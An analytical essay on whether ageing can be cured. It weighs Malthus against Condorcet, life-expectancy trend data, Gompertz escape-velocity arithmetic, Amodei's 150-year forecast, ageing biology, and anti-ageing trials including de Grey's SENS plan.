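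Malthus states his rule in both a strict and a loose form. The strict form allows people to expect only what has already happened, so it would have ruled out predicting the end of smallpox. No one had ever eradicated a human disease when Edward Jenner published his work on vaccination in 1798, the same year as Malthus's *Essay*. But Malthus also says that analogy has "great latitude", and that a forecast needs only some indication in past facts. By that standard a forecaster could have defended the end of smallpox, because doctors already knew that survivors rarely caught the disease again and had been deliberately infecting people with mild cases for decades. Condorcet's hope that medicine would end infectious disease had at least this evidence to support it, while Godwin's hope that people would learn to control their circulation by willpower had very little.

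Even the loose rule would have excluded some real discoveries, such as X-rays, which nobody in 1798 had any reason to predict. Malthus accepts this consequence, and says that a person who correctly predicted a discovery without any indication of it would deserve to be called a prophet but not a philosopher. That seems right, since a lucky guess is not a rational expectation.

Malthus goes wrong when he treats a lack of evidence for very long life as strong evidence against it. He says that human mortality is as well established as any law of nature, and that unlimited lengthening of life is as unlikely as stones rising instead of falling. But experience had shown without exception only that everybody dies, which Condorcet accepted. How late people might die is a different question, and Malthus himself allows that breeding might lengthen life a little. He also expects great discoveries in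 every science. If some of those will be surprises, a cautious person should leave some room for surprises about ageing, though not enough to justify predicting when they will come.

One of Malthus's examples shows how hard it is to recognise a permanent limit. He says astronomers had learned from experience not to expect much from very large telescopes, because of their narrow field, their lack of light and the blurring caused by the atmosphere. The largest telescope of his day, William Herschel's, had a mirror about 1.2 metres across and was awkward to use. Astronomers now have mirrors more than eight times as wide, correct for much of the blurring by computer, and have put other telescopes in orbit above the atmosphere. Perpetual motion, by contrast, has remained impossible, and physicists have since found the laws that explain why. Neither Malthus nor Condorcet could have known whether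 ageing was more like the telescope or the perpetual motion machine.

Condorcet and Malthus both thought forecasts should rest on past experience, but Condorcet looked at the growth of knowledge, which had been rapid, while Malthus looked at the length of human life, which as far as he could tell had not changed since records began. Malthus thought that recent discoveries had made clever men "elate and giddy", so that they expected the same success in subjects where nobody had shown any progress. His warning is useful because it identifies a specific mistake in choosing a base rate.

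### The longing for immortality

Malthus ends with the accusation that later critics have repeated most often. He says Condorcet and Godwin both rejected Christianity and its promise of eternal life but could not bear to give up immortality, so they brought it back in a form of their own. He calls this "a very curious instance of the longing of the soul after immortality". He adds that their version is unjust, because all the great and good people of the past stay dead while those who happen to be alive at the right time are saved. He says both men would have ridiculed a religion that taught such a thing.

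The complaint about injustice has no bearing on whether the forecast is true. Antibiotics work, even though they came too late for everyone who had already died of infection. Malthus's remark about longing is an attempt to explain why two intelligent men believed something for which he thought they had no good evidence. He rightly makes it after arguing that the evidence is poor.

Malthus's diagnosis is plausible but thinly supported. He infers a longing for immortality from the content of the belief, but he has to overstate that content, since Condorcet had denied that people would become immortal. Condorcet's closing lines, which Malthus does not discuss, are better evidence. They describe the thought of future progress as an "asylum" where a philosopher can forget his own misfortunes and the people persecuting him. Condorcet was in hiding, and the belief clearly gave him some of the comfort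 that a religion can give. But he was consoled by the whole prospect of a free and enlightened humanity, in which long life played a small part. He did not claim that he himself would live longer, so a wish to escape his own death is a poor explanation of what he wrote.

Malthus believed in a life after death and longed for immortality as much as anyone. He exempts his own belief from the rule about experience because, he argues, endless life on earth contradicts what people have always observed, while the resurrection of a "spiritual body" merely lies beyond what they can observe. He compares resurrection to an acorn growing into an oak, which would seem just as unlikely to someone who had never seen anything grow, though he admits that people have seen oaks grow and have not seen a resurrection. But this exemption favours beliefs that nobody can check. Condorcet's forecast is easier to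 refute, because anyone can find out whether people are living longer, and that ought to count in its favour. Malthus's inconsistency doesn't repair Godwin's reasoning or fill the gap in Condorcet's, but it does mean that he cannot dismiss their belief because of the longing behind it while keeping his own.

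## Do trends in life expectancy point to a cure for ageing?

Malthus said that clear proof of progress towards unlimited life would change his mind, but he had few reliable records of deaths. Demographers now have nearly two centuries of these records, and people on both sides of the argument about ageing cite the same figures.

### The record line

*Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) plots the highest national life expectancy for women in each year since 1840. The record rose from a little more than 45 years, in Sweden, to almost 85 at the end of the series, in Japan. The points lie very close to a straight line that rises by 0.243 years, or about three months, per year. The line for men is nearly as straight and rises by 0.222 years per year. Life expectancy in individual countries rose much less smoothly, but whenever progress slowed in the leading country, another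 took the lead.

Medicine has prolonged the lives of old people as well as saving the young. Before 1950 most of the gain in life expectancy came from fewer deaths at younger ages, and since then most has come from people living longer after 65. In 1950 a 65-year-old Japanese woman had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 100, and half a century later the chance was about 1 in 20. *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* (Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, 2021) reports that in Sweden an 85-year-old woman's risk of dying within the year fell from about 17 per cent in 1950 to 7 per cent in 2018.

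Oeppen and Vaupel thought the line could well continue, in which case the record would reach 100 in the 2060s. They had some reason to, since life expectancy had already passed several limits that experts had predicted. Olshansky, in *From Life Span to Health Span*, objects that they extrapolated the trend when they needed to consider biology. The world record for the mile fell steadily from 4 minutes 28 seconds in the mid-nineteenth century to 3 minutes 43 in 1999, and extending that line far enough would predict a mile run in no time at all. The comparison shows, as Malthus's sheep did, that steady improvement cannot prove there is no limit, but it leaves open where the rise in life expectancy will slow. For more than a century, extrapolation would also have predicted the next decade's mile record fairly well.

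Record life expectancy has also risen less steadily than the straight line suggests. Vaupel and colleagues report that when two French demographers, Vallin and Meslé, removed countries with doubtful early data, the record rose by 0.32 years a year from 1885 to 1960 and by 0.23 after that. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, from France's national demographic institute, attributes the slowdown to a shift from fighting infections to fighting heart disease, which lengthened life more slowly. The rise seems to have slowed further in recent years. The record was almost 85 around 2000 and would have been close to 89 by 2017 if it had followed the line, but Japanese women had reached only a little over 87 by then.

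### Slower averages and steadier leaders

In 2024, Olshansky and colleagues checked whether life expectancy was still rising at its twentieth-century pace. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, as well as in the United States and Hong Kong. Gains had slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made most of their progress recently. Even in Hong Kong, which has the longest life expectancy, the researchers expect only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100, compared with 3.1 and 1.3 per cent in the United States.

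Olshansky and colleagues, quoted in Farrelly's (2024) *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, conclude that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men, and that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing. By "radical life extension" they mean life expectancy rising by about 0.3 years annually, roughly the pace of the last century. Kurzweil expects it to rise by at least a year annually, more than three times as fast. Anyone who believes in a cure must therefore expect much faster gains than last century's, and Olshansky and colleagues think even that pace has ended.

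Three years earlier, Vaupel and colleagues had written that most children born this millennium would reach 100 if progress continued at the same pace. They acknowledged that death rates at high ages would have to fall much further for this to happen. The two groups' forecasts for today's children differ greatly, mainly because they disagree about how many deaths medicine will postpone among people in their eighties and nineties towards the end of this century.

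National averages hide regional differences. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tracks life expectancy from 1992 to 2019 in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries, with about 400 million people in all. In the 1990s, life expectancy in the average region rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–19 the gains had roughly halved, to 55 and 35 days. The table shows the average gains in the best and worst regions, which differed widely, in days per year. The membership of each group changes as regions move up and down the ranking.

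| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest life expectancy | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| All regions | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

In the 1990s, the trailing regions, such as those in eastern Germany after reunification, were adopting treatments and living conditions that the leading regions already had. Their life expectancy rose faster than the leaders', which raised the average gain. When they stopped catching up, the average gain fell below the leaders'. The average gain could therefore halve without the leaders nearing a limit. This also helps to reconcile the European results with those of Olshansky and colleagues, because a long-lived country can contain both kinds of region. France has leading regions in the south and east and trailing ones in the north, so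 its national gains can slow while life expectancy in its leading regions keeps rising.

Progress slowed between the ages of 55 and 74. Among women of those ages, the risk of dying fell by 2.1 per cent a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7 per cent a year in the 2010s. Among men, the annual fall shrank from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent. Between 75 and 84, the risk fell by about 1.5 per cent a year throughout the period. Bonnet and colleagues think that rising deaths among women in western Germany probably reflect smoking, which women there took up later than women in other countries.

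Olshansky attributes the slowdown to ageing bodies reaching their limits, not to bad habits or failing health care. If he were right, we would expect progress to slow first among the very old, but in Europe it slowed among people in late middle age. This is evidence against his explanation but doesn't refute it, because Vaupel and colleagues found little change in death rates after 100, the ages at which a limit set by ageing should matter most.

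The leading regions support optimism less than the description "stable" implies. Life expectancy for men in the top tenth of regions has roughly kept up with Oeppen and Vaupel's line, which rises by 81 days a year for men. The line for women rises by 89 days a year, but women in the top tenth gained only 44 days a year in the 2010s. Men started from a lower level and may simply be catching up with women. A region can also climb the ranking because healthy, well-paid people move there. Medicine alone is unlikely to explain why the western part of central London rose from 132nd place to first for men between 2005 and 2019.

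### What happens to people already alive

A few bad years can stall period life expectancy without shortening people's lives by much in the long run. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) therefore estimates how long people born in each year from 1939 to 2000 will live, in 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods gave a slower rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years, 37 to 52 per cent below the earlier pace. On these forecasts, people born in any year from 1939 to 2000 will live to less than 100 on average.

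More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five. In Switzerland, falling death rates among small children added 0.24 years to life expectancy with each year of birth from 1900 to 1938, but only 0.07 years afterwards, because so few were still dying. This part of the slowdown doesn't depend on forecasts, since everyone in the study has already grown up. When the researchers assumed that death rates at every age would fall twice as fast as forecast, the total Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per year of birth, well below the earlier 0.52.

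The size of the slowdown is less certain than its existence. Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, most of whom have died, and several gave forecasts that were too low. Errors of that size could explain 13 to 79 per cent of the gap between the old trend and the forecasts for the leading country, depending on the method. All the methods also rely on past patterns of mortality. If doctors could stop ageing in 2045, when people born in 1980 turn 65, the forecast for that group would be far too low.

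### What the past can say about untried treatments

In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), William Mair, who studies the molecular biology of ageing, accepts that medicine did not slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but adds that nobody had put any strategy for doing so into practice. Figures from those years therefore cannot show whether such a strategy would work. Blagosklonny (2021) likewise writes in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that researchers have extended the maximum lifespan of animals, but that people have not yet received treatments against ageing.

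De Grey is angrier in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity website Lifespan.io. He accepts the data of Olshansky and colleagues but complains that they call breakthroughs against ageing implausible in their title without arguing for it. The complaint is a little unfair, since they write that their limits "are not brick walls for longevity" and make an exception for treatments that target ageing. Both sides agree that life expectancy will rise slowly if medicine goes on treating one disease at a time.

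Mair's reply is correct, but if we can learn nothing from the past about treatments for ageing because there weren't any, then the rise from 45 to 87 is no evidence that such treatments are coming. Records of stagecoach speeds gave people in 1800 no reason either to rule out railways or to expect them. The long rise does support a more modest confidence that people will go on finding ways to postpone death.

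### How fast is escape velocity?

To see how far the trend is from escape velocity, one can add steady medical progress to the Gompertz law. Suppose that death rates at every age fall by the same percentage each year:

m(x, t) = A·exp(bx − ρt)

Here x is age, t is the number of years from now, and ρ (rho) is the yearly fall in mortality rates. With ρ at 0.02, every rate falls by about 2 per cent a year.

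Under this formula, a person aged x + (ρ/b)t in t years' time has the same risk of dying as a person aged x today, because the extra age adds ρt to the exponent and progress subtracts ρt. The whole schedule of risk therefore moves to later ages by ρ/b years per calendar year. If b is 0.10 and ρ is 0.02, it moves by 0.2 years per year, or ten years in fifty. Vaupel and colleagues found a similar shift in practice. A Frenchwoman of 70 in 2017 had the same risk of dying as one of 60 in 1967, and the average shift across four countries was about a decade. Once few people die young, life expectancy rises at nearly the same speed as the schedule moves, so these values of b and ρ also give a rate close to the slope of the record line.

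Meanwhile each living person gets a year older every year. Someone aged x now will be x + t in t years, and her risk will then be

A·exp(b(x + t) − ρt) = A·exp(bx) · exp((b − ρ)t)

The first part of the right-hand side, A·exp(bx), is her risk today, so her own risk grows at a rate of b − ρ. At the historical pace of progress, this rate is 0.08 a year. For Martin, the 60-year-old who expects a cure by 2045, risk would then double every 8.7 years instead of every 6.9. At 80, his risk would be about five times what it is now, compared with more than seven times without progress. That improvement is well worth having, but it would not stop him from ageing.

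His remaining life expectancy stops shrinking only if his risk of death stops growing, which requires ρ to equal b. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, put this threshold at a fall of about 10 per cent a year in death rates at every age, enough to cancel the rise in risk with each birthday. Death rates would halve every seven years. People of any age would face the risk that people a year younger had faced the year before, so life expectancy would rise by a year per year, as Steele's definition requires.

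Progress could come in steps. De Grey imagines each round of therapies giving people another 20 years or so. By the formula, each round would have to cut death rates by 86 per cent (1 − e⁻²), and researchers would have to repeat that cut every 20 years.

Reaching the threshold would help younger people far more than older people. An 80-year-old whose yearly risk of death stopped rising would have only about 20 years left on average, but a 50-year-old, whose risk is about 1 in 400, would have about 400. This is why de Grey suggested that, if death rates kept falling by 10 per cent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

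The current trend would never reach escape velocity, however long it continued. People would gain roughly a quarter of a year of life expectancy for every year they lived, so each year would still leave them with about three quarters of a year less to live. Oeppen and Vaupel themselves wrote that "modest annual increments in life expectancy will never lead to immortality". Forecasting escape velocity therefore means forecasting a break in the trend, after which death rates fall about five times as fast as before. Such a break may happen, but Kurzweil's date of 2032, if he means it for whole populations, leaves about six years for it, and improvement was slowing in the latest European figures.

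The formula makes several simplifications, most of which make the trend look more promising than it is. Death rates don't fall equally fast at every age. In the 2010s, men's risk of death in Western Europe fell by 2.4 per cent a year between 35 and 54 but by 1.4 per cent between 75 and 84, and Vaupel and colleagues warn that life expectancy will not reach 100 if medicine cannot lower death rates among centenarians. The formula also leaves out accidents, which keep everyone's risk above a minimum, and assumes that b is the same for everybody. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports a calculation by Olshansky and colleagues that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5 per cent cut in death rates, which is what the formula gives. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3 per cent cut, about twice what the formula gives.

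The formula also helps to assess a scenario that Olshansky hoped people would find ridiculous. In it, as the physician Peter Attia explains, Japanese women's life expectancy rises by 0.3 years a year for 75 years and reaches 110. Around one in five would then live past 120, and 6 per cent would reach 150. With the same life expectancy and b at 0.10, the formula also gives about one in five living past 120, but practically nobody reaching 150. For 6 per cent to get there, women over 120 would need an average yearly risk of death of only about 4 per cent, lower than that of an 80-year-old today. The 150-year-olds are therefore hard to believe in, but they come from an assumption about risk at extreme ages that a life expectancy of 110 does not require.

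### Is a lifespan of 150 "on trend"?

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is the most direct attempt to predict very long lives from the historical record. He writes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so doubling again to 150 in the twenty-first would be "on trend". He expects AI to compress that century of progress into a few years.

Amodei projects a doubling of life expectancy by extending a past ratio, but the record line rises by a steady number of years. On his figures, the twentieth century added 35 years. Another 35 would bring life expectancy to 110, but doubling it would take 75. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* gives a smaller proportional rise for the United States, from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, or 58 per cent. Discover's *Staying Alive* reports that Vaupel extended the record line to 2150 and got an average of 122.5 years.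 At 0.243 years a year, the line would not reach 150 until the 2270s.

The earlier doubling also came largely from saving people who would have died young, which a country can do only once. If half of a population died at birth and the other half at 80, the average life would last 40 years. Saving all the babies would raise the average to 80, but still nobody would live past 80, and there would be no more babies to save. Real history was less extreme. *A set of indicators for decomposing the secular increase of life expectancy* (Rousson and Paccaud, 2010) attributes about half of the Swiss rise between 1876 and 2006 to fewer premature deaths and half to later deaths in old age. A second doubling would have to come entirely from later deaths in old age.

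Amodei concedes that slowing ageing would take different methods from those that prevented "(mostly childhood) premature deaths". But he argues in a footnote that smooth trends in complex things always combine very different components, so science would probably find a way to continue this one. The argument is reasonable, and the record line supports it, since progress among the old took over when progress among children ran out. But continuing the line would add only about 24 years in a century. Amodei put the case more carefully at the World Economic Forum in Davos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports him saying that *if* one believes ordinary research would double the human lifespan in 100 years, then AI might do it in five to ten. The trend gives no reason to believe that ordinary research would double it in that time.

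Doubling the length of life by adding 70 years would mean lowering death rates at every age until each level of risk arrived 70 years later. Under the Gompertz law, this requires a cut of e⁷, or about 1,100-fold. An 80-year-old's yearly risk of death would have to fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 22,000, which is lower than the risk children face today. Between 1950 and 2018, the death rate of 85-year-old Swedish women fell about 2.4-fold. If death rates fell by 2 per cent a year, a 1,100-fold cut would take 350 years.

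Faster progress would shorten the wait considerably. If death rates fell as much in ten years as they historically have in a hundred, ρ would be 0.20 for that decade, which is twice escape velocity. At the end of it, Martin would be 70 and have the same risk of dying as a 50-year-old today. So a believer who expects AI to speed up medicine tenfold doesn't need the past trend to contain a doubling, but she does need a good reason to expect the speed-up, and new treatments would have to reach patients as fast as researchers invent them. Even then, ten years at that speed would add only about 20 years to life expectancy, and raising it to 150 would take about 35 years.

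The other way to reach 150 is to make risk rise more slowly with age, by lowering b. Suppose a treatment given to people at 30 lowered b from 0.10 to about 0.034 without changing their current risk. Their risk would then double every 20 years instead of every seven, and they would live to about 150 on average. A threefold cut in b at 30 thus achieves as much as a 1,100-fold cut in death rates, but someone first treated at 80 would gain only about four years.

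Vaupel and colleagues include something similar in their list of possible breakthroughs, a treatment after which it would take two years to grow one year older. They call it the most significant item on the list and perhaps a less likely one. If it began at 30, it would raise the average length of life from about 81 to about 119. There is little sign of such a change in the historical record, because progress has mostly shifted the risk of death to later ages without making it rise more slowly with age. Christensen (2023), in *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD*, describes comparisons of several populations of non-human primates which also suggest that life expectancy can improve but the rate at which risk rises with age probably cannot be slowed. These comparisons are evidence about the effects of better conditions, since none of the animals had received a drug designed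 to slow ageing.

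## What does biology show about stopping or reversing ageing?

Records of past deaths cannot show what an untried treatment would do, so anyone who expects a cure has to look to biology for support. Other species provide good evidence that a body can age very slowly, but only weak evidence about what a drug could do for someone who is already 60.

### Species that barely age

The Gompertz law fits people and mice, but some animals don't follow it. *Cellular Senescence*, a 2021 review, lists the rougheye rockfish among species with "negligible senescence", whose health and mortality rates don't seem to worsen with age. The review gives the fish an average lifespan of 205 years, but that is the age of the oldest known specimen.

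The naked mole-rat is a better comparison for humans because it is a mammal. It is about the size of a mouse, yet it can live for more than 30 years, while a mouse rarely reaches four. In 2018 Calico, a company that Google founded to study ageing, analysed the records of about 3,000 captive mole-rats and found that an adult's risk of dying was about 1 in 10,000 per day, however old it was. That is about 3.6 per cent a year, roughly the risk for an American man of 75, so an animal that hardly ages can still die fairly often.

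Claims that a species doesn't age have often failed under closer study. Nelson and Masel (2017), in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, point out that turtles and naked mole-rats were both thought not to age until field data showed decline in turtles and vets found cancers in mole-rats. Very old animals are scarce, so a late rise in mortality is easy to miss. Still, naked mole-rats are about the size of mice and can live about ten times as long, so being a small mammal doesn't fix the pace of ageing. But evolution produced the mole-rat by changing genes that act from conception onwards, so its long life doesn't show that an adult mouse or human could be made to age as slowly.

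Oxford University Press' *Stem Cells* describes how the jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii* can return from its adult form to an essentially embryonic state. A person who did the same would lose their brain as well as the signs of ageing.

Optimists also point to the germ line, the eggs and sperm and the cells that make them. Everyone alive descends from an unbroken chain of dividing cells more than three billion years old. Nelson and Masel attribute the chain's survival to selection. Every generation starts from a single cell, competition between sperm removes some defective ones, and individuals whose cells fail to cooperate tend to leave no offspring. The line lasts because most of its branches die out, so this process doesn't help preserve an individual body.

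Cloning is better evidence that ageing can be reversed. Scientists have made healthy young animals from the cells of adults, so an adult cell still has the instructions for a young body, and an egg can reset the cell to use them. This shows that single cells can be rejuvenated. A brain is harder to rejuvenate because what it does depends on how billions of cells are connected.

### Must every body age?

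Most biologists explain ageing by the weakness of natural selection late in life. Selection removes a mutation that kills people at 20 much faster than one that kills them at 80, which has little effect on how many children they have. Some genes also help an organism early in life but harm it later. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* (Austad and Hoffman, 2018) describes this trade-off as common and perhaps ubiquitous. On either account, ageing is a fault that selection did little to remove, and doctors might hope to treat it.

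Nelson and Masel argue that bodies would age even if selection against ageing were perfect:

1. Cells pick up damage that they pass on when they divide, and most of it is harmful.
2. A body needs its cells to have *vigour*, meaning that they function well, and to *cooperate*, meaning that they do things that are costly to themselves but good for the body, such as dying when neighbouring cells signal them to. Most damage mainly affects one or the other.
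3. If cells do not compete with one another, nothing clears out the sluggish ones, and average vigour falls.
4. If cells do compete, vigorous cells replace sluggish ones. But a cell that has stopped cooperating grows faster than its neighbours, so its descendants spread, in the worst case as cancer, and average cooperation falls.
5. A body must have some level of competition between its cells, even if that level is zero. It therefore loses vigour or cooperation whatever the level is.

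For a body of constant size, the argument takes the form of two equations:

Δv = α·cov(v, f)/F + D_v

Δc = α·cov(c, f)/F + D_c

Here Δv and Δc are the changes in average vigour and average cooperation over one time step, α is the share of cells that compete, f is a cell's competitive strength, and F is the average of f. The covariance is positive if cells with more of a trait tend to win. D_v and D_c stand for new damage and are always negative. Because vigorous cells win and cooperative cells lose, competition can make up for the damage to vigour but reduces cooperation further.

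Nelson and Masel also ran a simulation in which a cell had a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of losing its vigour and a 1 in 100,000 chance of ceasing to cooperate. When they switched off the second kind of damage, competition between cells maintained a stock of working cells indefinitely. With both kinds, competition only slowed the loss, and cancerous cells eventually spread. Requiring two hits to disable a cell delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

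Nelson and Masel discuss a gap in the argument. If the sluggish cells were also the uncooperative ones, competition would remove both faults together. Something like this happens in the thymus, where fresh cells from the bone marrow displace more degraded ones. They say it cannot last because the marrow's own stem cells wear out. But their model describes a body without medical intervention. Doctors might grow new cells in a laboratory, discard any with dangerous mutations, and infuse the rest every few years. This would be consistent with their equations, though nobody knows how to do it for a whole body.

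The published replies mostly reduce the argument's importance rather than refute it. Mitteldorf (2017), in *In the press this week*, correctly objects that the proof does not establish how long the decline must take. At the simulation's rate of damage, and without competition, half the cells would lose their vigour in about 700 steps, which is two years if a step is a day and 70,000 years if it is a century. Nelson and Masel concede that defences against cancer might slow ageing "perhaps even to negligible rates".

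Mitteldorf's counterexample is weaker. He cites Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah that grows from one root system, and puts its age at 80,000 years, though other estimates start at around 16,000. Each trunk dies after a century or so and another grows, so Pando is more like a family than a body. Nelson and Masel also note that stiff plant tissue stops cancerous cells from spreading. People could not have tissue that stiff and still move.

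Other researchers suggested in 2018 that cells might escape ageing by alternating between competition and cooperation, as in Parrondo's paradox, where a gambler wins by switching between two losing games. Nelson and Masel rejected the idea in *Unicellular survival precludes Parrondo's paradox* (2018). *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition* later reported that, in a model, alternation can lengthen life and delay cancer. But Nelson and Masel had already allowed that varying the competition could slow ageing.

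*Forget about major life extension* (Bownds, 2018) approvingly quotes a commentary that attributes the damage to cells to the second law of thermodynamics. The law means that molecular accidents will happen, but they need not build up in a body that takes in energy and can use it for repairs. Germ lines have lasted for billions of years under the same law.

If Nelson and Masel are right, no body can keep itself from ageing forever. This rules out the possibility claim only in its strictest sense. Suppose a treatment lowered b, the steepness of the Gompertz curve, from 0.1 to 0.0001. The patient would still age, but their risk of death would take nearly 7,000 years to double.

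### Longer lives for worms and mice

Researchers can change how long animals live. The table lists some of the largest gains and the most relevant result in a longer-lived animal.

| Animal and treatment | Change in lifespan |
|---|---|
| Worm, one gene in the insulin pathway weakened | about twice as long |
| Worm, another gene in that pathway disabled completely | up to ten times as long |
| Mouse, born without growth hormone and two other hormones | about 50% longer (males), 70% (females) |
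| Mouse, high dose of rapamycin from nine months of age | 23% longer (males), 26% (females) |
| Rhesus monkey, about 30% less food | longer in one trial, no change in another |

Rapamycin, a drug used to prevent the rejection of transplanted kidneys, has the best support. The US government's Interventions Testing Program gives each candidate drug to genetically varied mice in three laboratories at once, and rapamycin has repeatedly lengthened their lives, even when treatment began in late middle age. The programme found no benefit from resveratrol, nicotinamide riboside or fisetin, which are all sold as anti-ageing supplements.

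The most striking results come from the animals least like us. An adult worm's cells do not divide, except those that make eggs and sperm, so it has almost no risk of cancer. A treatment can therefore keep its cells going without making tumours more likely. Most laboratory mice die of cancer, and doctors use close relatives of rapamycin as cancer drugs, so some of the gain from rapamycin in mice may come from fewer tumours rather than slower ageing.

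De Grey expects the gains from treatments that imitate hunger to shrink further in people. Many animals age more slowly when food is short, which lets them put off breeding until a famine ends. Famines seldom last more than a year or two, so De Grey thinks long-lived species may gain the same number of extra years as short-lived ones, rather than the same percentage. An extra year adds about 40 per cent to a mouse's life but little more than 1 per cent to a person's. Rapamycin extends the lives of mice by about seven months. If De Grey is right, people might also gain about seven months, whereas the same percentage gain would give them about 20 years.

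Some human evidence supports the lower end of that range. People with Laron syndrome, a rare inherited condition, cannot respond to growth hormone, and mice with the same defect live much longer than normal. A well-studied group of people with the syndrome in Ecuador has very little cancer or diabetes but does not seem to live longer than unaffected relatives, partly because many die in accidents or from drinking.

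Percentages can also make a result look larger than it is. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (Ringel, Ringel and Caplan, 2025) reports that reprogramming, which uses genes active in embryos to reset cells, extended the remaining life of old mice by more than 100 per cent. The mice were 124 weeks old when the experiment began. Untreated mice lived about 9 more weeks and treated mice about 18, so total lifespan rose from about 133 weeks to 142, or 7 per cent. That is still remarkable for animals so close to death, and it matters for the personal claim, since most people who hope for a cure are not young. But the experiment was small, and the mice still died of old age.

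### Trials in people

No treatment has been shown to slow or reverse ageing in humans, according to *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues, 2024). Trials so far have tested narrower effects, with mixed results.

Early results for rapamycin and similar drugs were promising. In a trial that reported in 2014, older volunteers who took a related drug for six weeks responded about 20 per cent better to a flu vaccine. The company resTORbio then tested another drug of this kind on about 1,000 people over 65, but it did not prevent respiratory illness, and the company stopped the programme in 2019. In the later PEARL trial, healthy people aged 50 to 85 took rapamycin or a placebo every week for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce fat around the organs, the trial's main measure. Women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain,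 but a few differences will usually appear by chance when a trial measures many outcomes.

Senolytics are drugs that kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but linger and cause inflammation. In old mice, one pair of these drugs, dasatinib and quercetin, lengthened remaining life by 36 per cent. Fourteen patients with lung scarring walked further after three weeks on the same pair, but the trial had no control group. In a larger trial, half of 60 postmenopausal women took the drugs on and off for 20 weeks, and their rate of bone breakdown did not fall significantly. Another senolytic, from Unity Biotechnology, relieved arthritic knees no better than a placebo in 183 patients.

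Infusions of young blood plasma had also rejuvenated old mice in some respects. Mitteldorf reports that the company Alkahest gave young plasma to people with Alzheimer's disease, but it did not change the course of their mental decline. He adds that a rival researcher, Irina Conboy, had told him months earlier that the dose was too small and the treatment too short. Her prediction deserves more weight than an excuse made afterwards would, though Mitteldorf published it only once the result was known.

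Partial reprogramming reached human trials more recently. Fully reprogrammed cells lose their specialised identity and can form tumours, so researchers switch on only some of the reprogramming genes, or switch them on only briefly. In January 2026 US regulators allowed Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to begin a trial in people with glaucoma or a type of optic nerve stroke. Doctors inject three genes into one eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic that switches them on. The company leaves out a fourth gene that promotes cancer. The trial mainly tests safety. Restored sight would be strong evidence that reprogramming works in human tissue, but the eye is small, enclosed and easy to monitor. A treatment for ageing would have to reach nearly every organ without causing cancer.

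None of these trials could have shown that a drug stops ageing, so their failures do not show that stopping it is impossible. But one step in Martin's forecast is that a treatment that works in mice will also work in people. Several of the treatments with the most promising results in mice have now had a fair first test in humans, and most have disappointed, so believers should be less confident in that step than they were.

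### De Grey's plan to repair the damage

Most of these treatments aim to slow ageing. De Grey thinks it would be easier to let damage happen and clear it up before it causes disease. Doctors would then not need to understand or alter the whole chemistry of the body, and the treatment could help people who are already old. His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), covers seven kinds of damage.

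| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Loss of cells | Replace them with stem cells |
| Mutations that lead to cancer | Remove cells' ability to rebuild telomeres, the chromosome tips that shorten as they divide |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which power the cell | Put spare copies of the genes in the nucleus |
| Unwanted cells that will not die | Kill them |
| Links that stiffen the proteins between cells | Break the links with drugs |
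| Waste outside cells | Get the immune system to clear it |
| Waste inside cells | Add enzymes that digest it |

De Grey's most drastic proposal is to prevent cancer by removing cells' ability to rebuild their telomeres. Healthy cells would eventually stop dividing too, so patients would need new stem cells about every ten years. Nelson and Masel say a body must run out of fresh cells, and de Grey would in effect supply them from outside.

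He thinks the list is complete because biologists have found no new kind of damage in decades. That is some evidence, but only about bodies that last 120 years at most. A body that lasted 200 years might fail in ways nobody has seen yet.

Since then, doctors have tested one of the seven repairs in large trials. Lecanemab, an antibody, clears amyloid, a protein that builds up between brain cells in Alzheimer's disease. Among about 1,800 patients, those on the drug declined 27 per cent more slowly over 18 months than those on a placebo. Removing the amyloid helped a little but did not restore what they had lost. De Grey could reply that treatment came too late, or that the other kinds of damage were still there. Both replies are plausible, but the second implies that it is hard to tell whether the plan is failing by testing one repair at a time.

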